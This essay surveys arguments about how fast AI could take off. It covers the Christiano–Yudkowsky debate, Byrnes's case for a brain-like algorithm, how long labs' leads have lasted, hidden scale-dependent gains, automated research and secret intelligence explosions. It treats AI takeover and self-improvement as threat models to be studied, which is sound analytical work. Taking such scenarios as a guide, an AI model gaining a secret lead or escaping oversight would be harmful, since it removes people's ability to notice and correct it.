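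The argument depends on competition. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI system that could take over the world, then six months earlier half that money would have bought a weaker but hugely profitable system, and a rival should already have paid for it. Christiano expects larger jumps where few people have been trying. In a 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he attributed AlphaGo's jump to a large laboratory entering a field of individual programmers. He did not expect a similar jump in an industry that already spends hundreds of billions of dollars.

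Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky accepted that every invention has precursors, but argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% as well as their first aeroplane, and no digital currency with most of Bitcoin's ideas had a tenth as many transactions a year earlier. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but have developed none of our technology. AlphaGo added little to known methods but still broke the trend in computer Go.

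Yudkowsky's strongest example is the nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, almost none are left after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, their number grows about 22,000-fold. A small difference between two reactors can therefore determine whether the reaction sustains itself. Yudkowsky thinks AI systems able to improve themselves will have a similar threshold. He also expected regulation to keep weaker systems from affecting the economy much, so the economic warning that Christiano predicted might never come.

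Christiano answered that if some system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month and would have taken off first. This is persuasive if the speed of self-improvement rises gradually, but not if the earlier system falls just short of the threshold for explosive improvement and its improvements die out.

They also disagreed about what AlphaGo showed. Christiano first estimated from differences in stones that DeepMind's Go programs were about five or six years ahead of schedule. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked this unit in hindsight because it made the record look smooth. Christiano recalculated in Elo points and raised his best guess for the strongest program to about ten years, which would count as a discontinuity even under AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. He kept his general view because he had always expected jumps in neglected fields.

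If a company spent $1 billion on a new technology and suddenly earned $100 billion a year from it, that would be strong evidence against Christiano's view. He predicted that AI programming assistants would start nearly useless and improve steadily. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if they stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. This makes Yudkowsky's view hard to test before the event it predicts, which was Christiano's main complaint.

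AI's programming ability has since improved along the path Christiano described, though steeply. METR's time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview three years later, with many models in between. The mathematics results of 2026 fit Yudkowsky's point about precursors better. Models that were already very good at hard problems had solved almost none of the famous ones, but slightly later models solved dozens.

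### Could a new kind of AI rise from obscurity?

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that language models, which have improved gradually, are the wrong technology to judge from. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field, to come from a different learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, and never from language models. His main evidence is that the human brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome and differs little from a chimpanzee's, yet the same design let people invent farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm exists and that nobody has found it yet.

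He guesses that once such an algorithm does anything impressive, superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of further research and two calendar years. *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, puts the research at millions of person-years. He also expects the new algorithm to need about a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP, which tens of thousands of groups could afford.

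He expects the interval to be short because he thinks the two kinds of AI learn differently. A language model imitates human text, so it becomes useful early but then has trouble going beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaGo Zero did. It would look useless for a long time, and its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems by the time it matched people.

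Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large potential profits, as AI Impacts' survey also suggests. His counterexamples are wheels on suitcases, a baseball bat with a new shape, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The first two are minor products, and nuclear chain reactions relied on new physics. As examples of how quickly AI has changed before, he also notes that deep learning was a backwater in 2012 and that the first large language models came only five years before GPT-4.

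Another of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, which had stayed unproved despite a million-dollar prize. Its proof in November 2026 supports his narrow point that people can miss something for a very long time even when they badly want it. But a mathematician found it with help from language models, which Byrnes had expected to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines. This weakens his case that the next great idea must come from outside the present technology and that people will have to find it.

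A long reply below the essay applies Christiano's argument to brain-like AI. The commenter expects the first version of any new algorithm to be inefficient, so someone would get the algorithm working on a huge cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Developers could also combine the algorithm with language models, which would spread the gain over time. Even a simple idea can take years to develop. The commenter thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, though it took many years of research to get there.

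The history of Go supports the commenter on efficiency, since AlphaGo Zero needed enormous amounts of compute and others only later cut the requirement about fiftyfold. But it supports Byrnes on speed. By the commenter's own figures, one AlphaGo Zero training run went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to beyond the best in roughly 25 hours. The commenter warns that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and estimates that going from a skilled amateur to far above any human takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. At the current fivefold yearly growth, that increase would take two to three and a half years. But a company that already owned the chips could make the same gain as fast as it could run the training.

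Byrnes's prediction would look wrong if researchers spent hundreds of person-years on a promising brain-like system and it improved only slowly. It would also look weaker if language models did something he says they never will, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help.

Whether an insight gives its owner a sudden lead also depends heavily on how different the new approach is. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmarks leading to current models, including deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. The last two built on the transformer, so companies could add them to models they already had. An algorithm that shared only the basic idea of a neural network with current models would fit Byrnes's scenario better, but the field has not had a change that deep since at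 least 2010.

### How long have leads lasted?

Rivals have usually matched a famous result within about a year of learning of it.

| System | First public result | What its owner disclosed | When a rival matched it | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | January 2016, for a match played in October 2015 | The full method, at the same time | November 2016: Zen won an even game against the leading professional Cho Chikun | Published details |
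| AlphaFold 2 | November 2020 | An outline within days; the full method and code in July 2021 | Mid-2021: a university group came close | Published outline and the group's own ideas |
| o1 | September 2024 | Scores and general principles, but no training recipe | January 2025: DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning; OpenAI suspected that it had also used OpenAI's outputs |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Scores, but no method | By May 2026 on one estimate of cybersecurity skill: GPT-5.5 | Not disclosed; probably independent |

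The Mythos Preview entry is the least certain, because Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5.5 was still several months behind Mythos Preview in cybersecurity. OpenAI probably did not copy Anthropic. OpenAI's pre-training had begun to improve faster around March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and few outsiders could use the model at first, which made it hard to train on its outputs.

DeepSeek's case suggests that rivals may catch up even when a company publishes little about its advance. OpenAI hid o1's full chain of thought, but the main ingredients of reasoning models were already public, and DeepSeek had published its own method for this kind of training months before o1 came out. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up within months while using less training compute. o1 also showed that the approach worked, so rivals knew where to focus their effort.

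The table dates each advance from when its owner revealed the result, but the owner may have had the method much earlier. This seriously limits what the table can show about secret insights. Press reports described an OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning, called Q*, in November 2023. If that was an early form of o1, OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek was at least 14 months, not four. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, seems to have kept an even longer lead over open models.

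Matching a developer's first result is also easier than catching up with the developer. Weeks after Zen beat Cho, a newer version of DeepMind's AlphaGo won sixty games in a row against top professionals.

### Why a secret jump is hard to find

An insight that matters only at large scale can look worthless in a small experiment. Suppose a new design matches the transformer at 10²² FLOP, and its compute-equivalent gain over the transformer rises 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, as the transformer's did over the LSTM. The new design would then perform worse than the transformer in any experiment below 10²² FLOP and better in any above it.

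| Compute used in the test (FLOP) | Gain over the transformer |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.03 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.17 |
| 10²² | 1 |
| 10²⁴ | 6 |
| 10²⁶ | 33 |

A university group working at 10¹⁸ FLOP would find that the design needed 33 times as much compute as a transformer, and would probably drop it. A careful group could test two sizes and notice the gap closing, but it would then have to rely on an extrapolation over many orders of magnitude, whereas a large company could run a bigger test.

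Forethought concludes that compute can partly replace good judgement about which ideas to pursue, because growing budgets make such a design easier to notice. Several companies have budgets of similar size, so a long secret lead is less likely. A small group probably won't find the design early, and if a large company finds it first, others will probably find it soon after.

Discovering an innovation has often taken little compute, however. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett estimated the compute used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. The experiments for the transformer, including all the variants its designers tested, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. The largest training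 runs now use more than two million times as much. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute in total because they only made known calculations more efficient, although some needed many chips for a short test.

Barnett then asked how many of these experiments would have been possible under a legal limit on compute. A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have allowed about half of them, as would a limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concludes that such limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

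The catalogue doesn't weight innovations by importance, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. It also leaves out failed experiments and the later work of testing an idea at scale, which may take far more compute than the original paper. However, researchers under a compute limit would probably use their compute more carefully. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount used also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical one will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, which few groups outside large companies could afford.

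The transformer is evidence for both sides of the debate. It is the most valuable innovation in the catalogue, and discovering it took only eight GPUs, which makes Byrnes's obscure team more plausible. But at that scale it advanced translation by only about a year, and getting the rest of its value took years of growth in compute. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's designers, has bet that progress again depends more on research ideas than on scale. This record suggests that such ideas can take little compute to find but much more to exploit.

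### How a jump could still happen

A single insight would most plausibly produce a sudden lead if a company found the design in the table above. The chips that were missing in 2017 now exist, so the company could move from a test at 10²² FLOP to a full run at 10²⁶ as soon as it had a cluster free. The 33-fold gain equals about three years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year. Staff would see the gain grow through a series of larger tests, but outsiders would see only the finished model.

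Christiano accepted in 2021 that an insight like this could cause a fast takeoff. His example was a field whose methods stopped improving at 10²⁵ FLOP while researchers had 10³⁰ available, until someone found a method that was more than ten times as efficient. He thought this unlikely because fields tend to progress more smoothly as they grow. The scenario also requires every rival to miss the method while compute grows by several orders of magnitude, and companies that can no longer improve by scaling have a strong reason to look for a replacement.

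A company could also save up several smaller gains and release them together. Five improvements of 1.6-fold each would give a gain of about tenfold if they combined fully, which they often do not. AlphaFold 2 combined several ideas that DeepMind had developed in private, and OpenAI's 2026 improvement in pre-training reportedly followed two years of unused research. Such a release looks to outsiders like one great insight. Rivals can match it more easily than a single deep secret, because they can find many of the pieces separately.

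Automated research could turn a small lead into a large one without any exceptional insight. If one company's AI systems let it advance twice as fast as its rivals, it would gain a further year's lead every year. The pace could also keep rising, because better AI would do better research. Epoch AI explains that whether it does depends on the returns to research, which can be thought of as the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles once. In the simplest model, where AI does all the research, returns of 2 mean that each doubling in efficiency takes about 30% less time than the one before. With returns of 0.5, each takes twice as long as the one before, so progress keeps slowing. Progress speeds up only if returns are above 1, and published estimates fall both above and below that.

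Innovations that depend on scale make the outcome harder to predict. If most past gains required growing compute, AI researchers confined to a fixed number of chips might soon run out of improvements. But Forethought points out that if companies first scale up to 10³² FLOP, automated researchers might find many methods unavailable at around 10²⁷ FLOP. Carl Shulman, who took part in the 2021 debate, thought this kind of feedback could produce extremely fast progress by itself. Anyone who also expects a rare algorithmic jump at the same moment is assuming a second unlikely event.

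The essay *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* argues that a company could keep such a period of rapid progress secret even without government security measures. Its author presents it as opinion rather than rigorous analysis, and later gave more weight to the chance that whistleblowers could make credible claims about such progress. Recent experience suggests that secrecy could last for some time. METR dates Anthropic's faster progress from October 2025, but METR's estimate became public only in late 2026.
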